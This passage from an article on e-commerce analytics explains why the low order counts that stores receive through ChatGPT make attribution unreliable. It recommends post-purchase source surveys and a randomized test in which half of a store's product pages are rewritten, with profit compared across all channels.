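| 10,000 | 40 | About 3.5 years |
| 100,000 | 400 | About 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | About 2 weeks |

Counting only visits that start on a product page would roughly double these times. Even a large sample of stores can have too few orders for a reliable comparison. Search Engine Land reported that the 94 brands Visibility Labs studied, each with annual sales of at least $1 million, received only 15 to 37 ChatGPT orders between them in some months of early 2025. A count of 15 could easily have been 8 or 25 by chance.

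Visibility Labs also recommends asking customers after they pay how they found the product. This catches people who found it through ChatGPT but never clicked a link there. The question should let customers choose more than one source, since many will have used more than one. Merchants still can't tell from the answers which customers would have bought without ChatGPT.

Before paying to rewrite its whole catalogue, a larger store could rewrite a random half of its product pages and leave the rest unchanged for a few months. It should compare the change in profit from the two sets across all channels, because counting only AI referrals would leave out people who arrive through Google and any loss of search traffic. Similar products should go in the same set, so that a sale that moves from one product to a similar one doesn't count as a gain.
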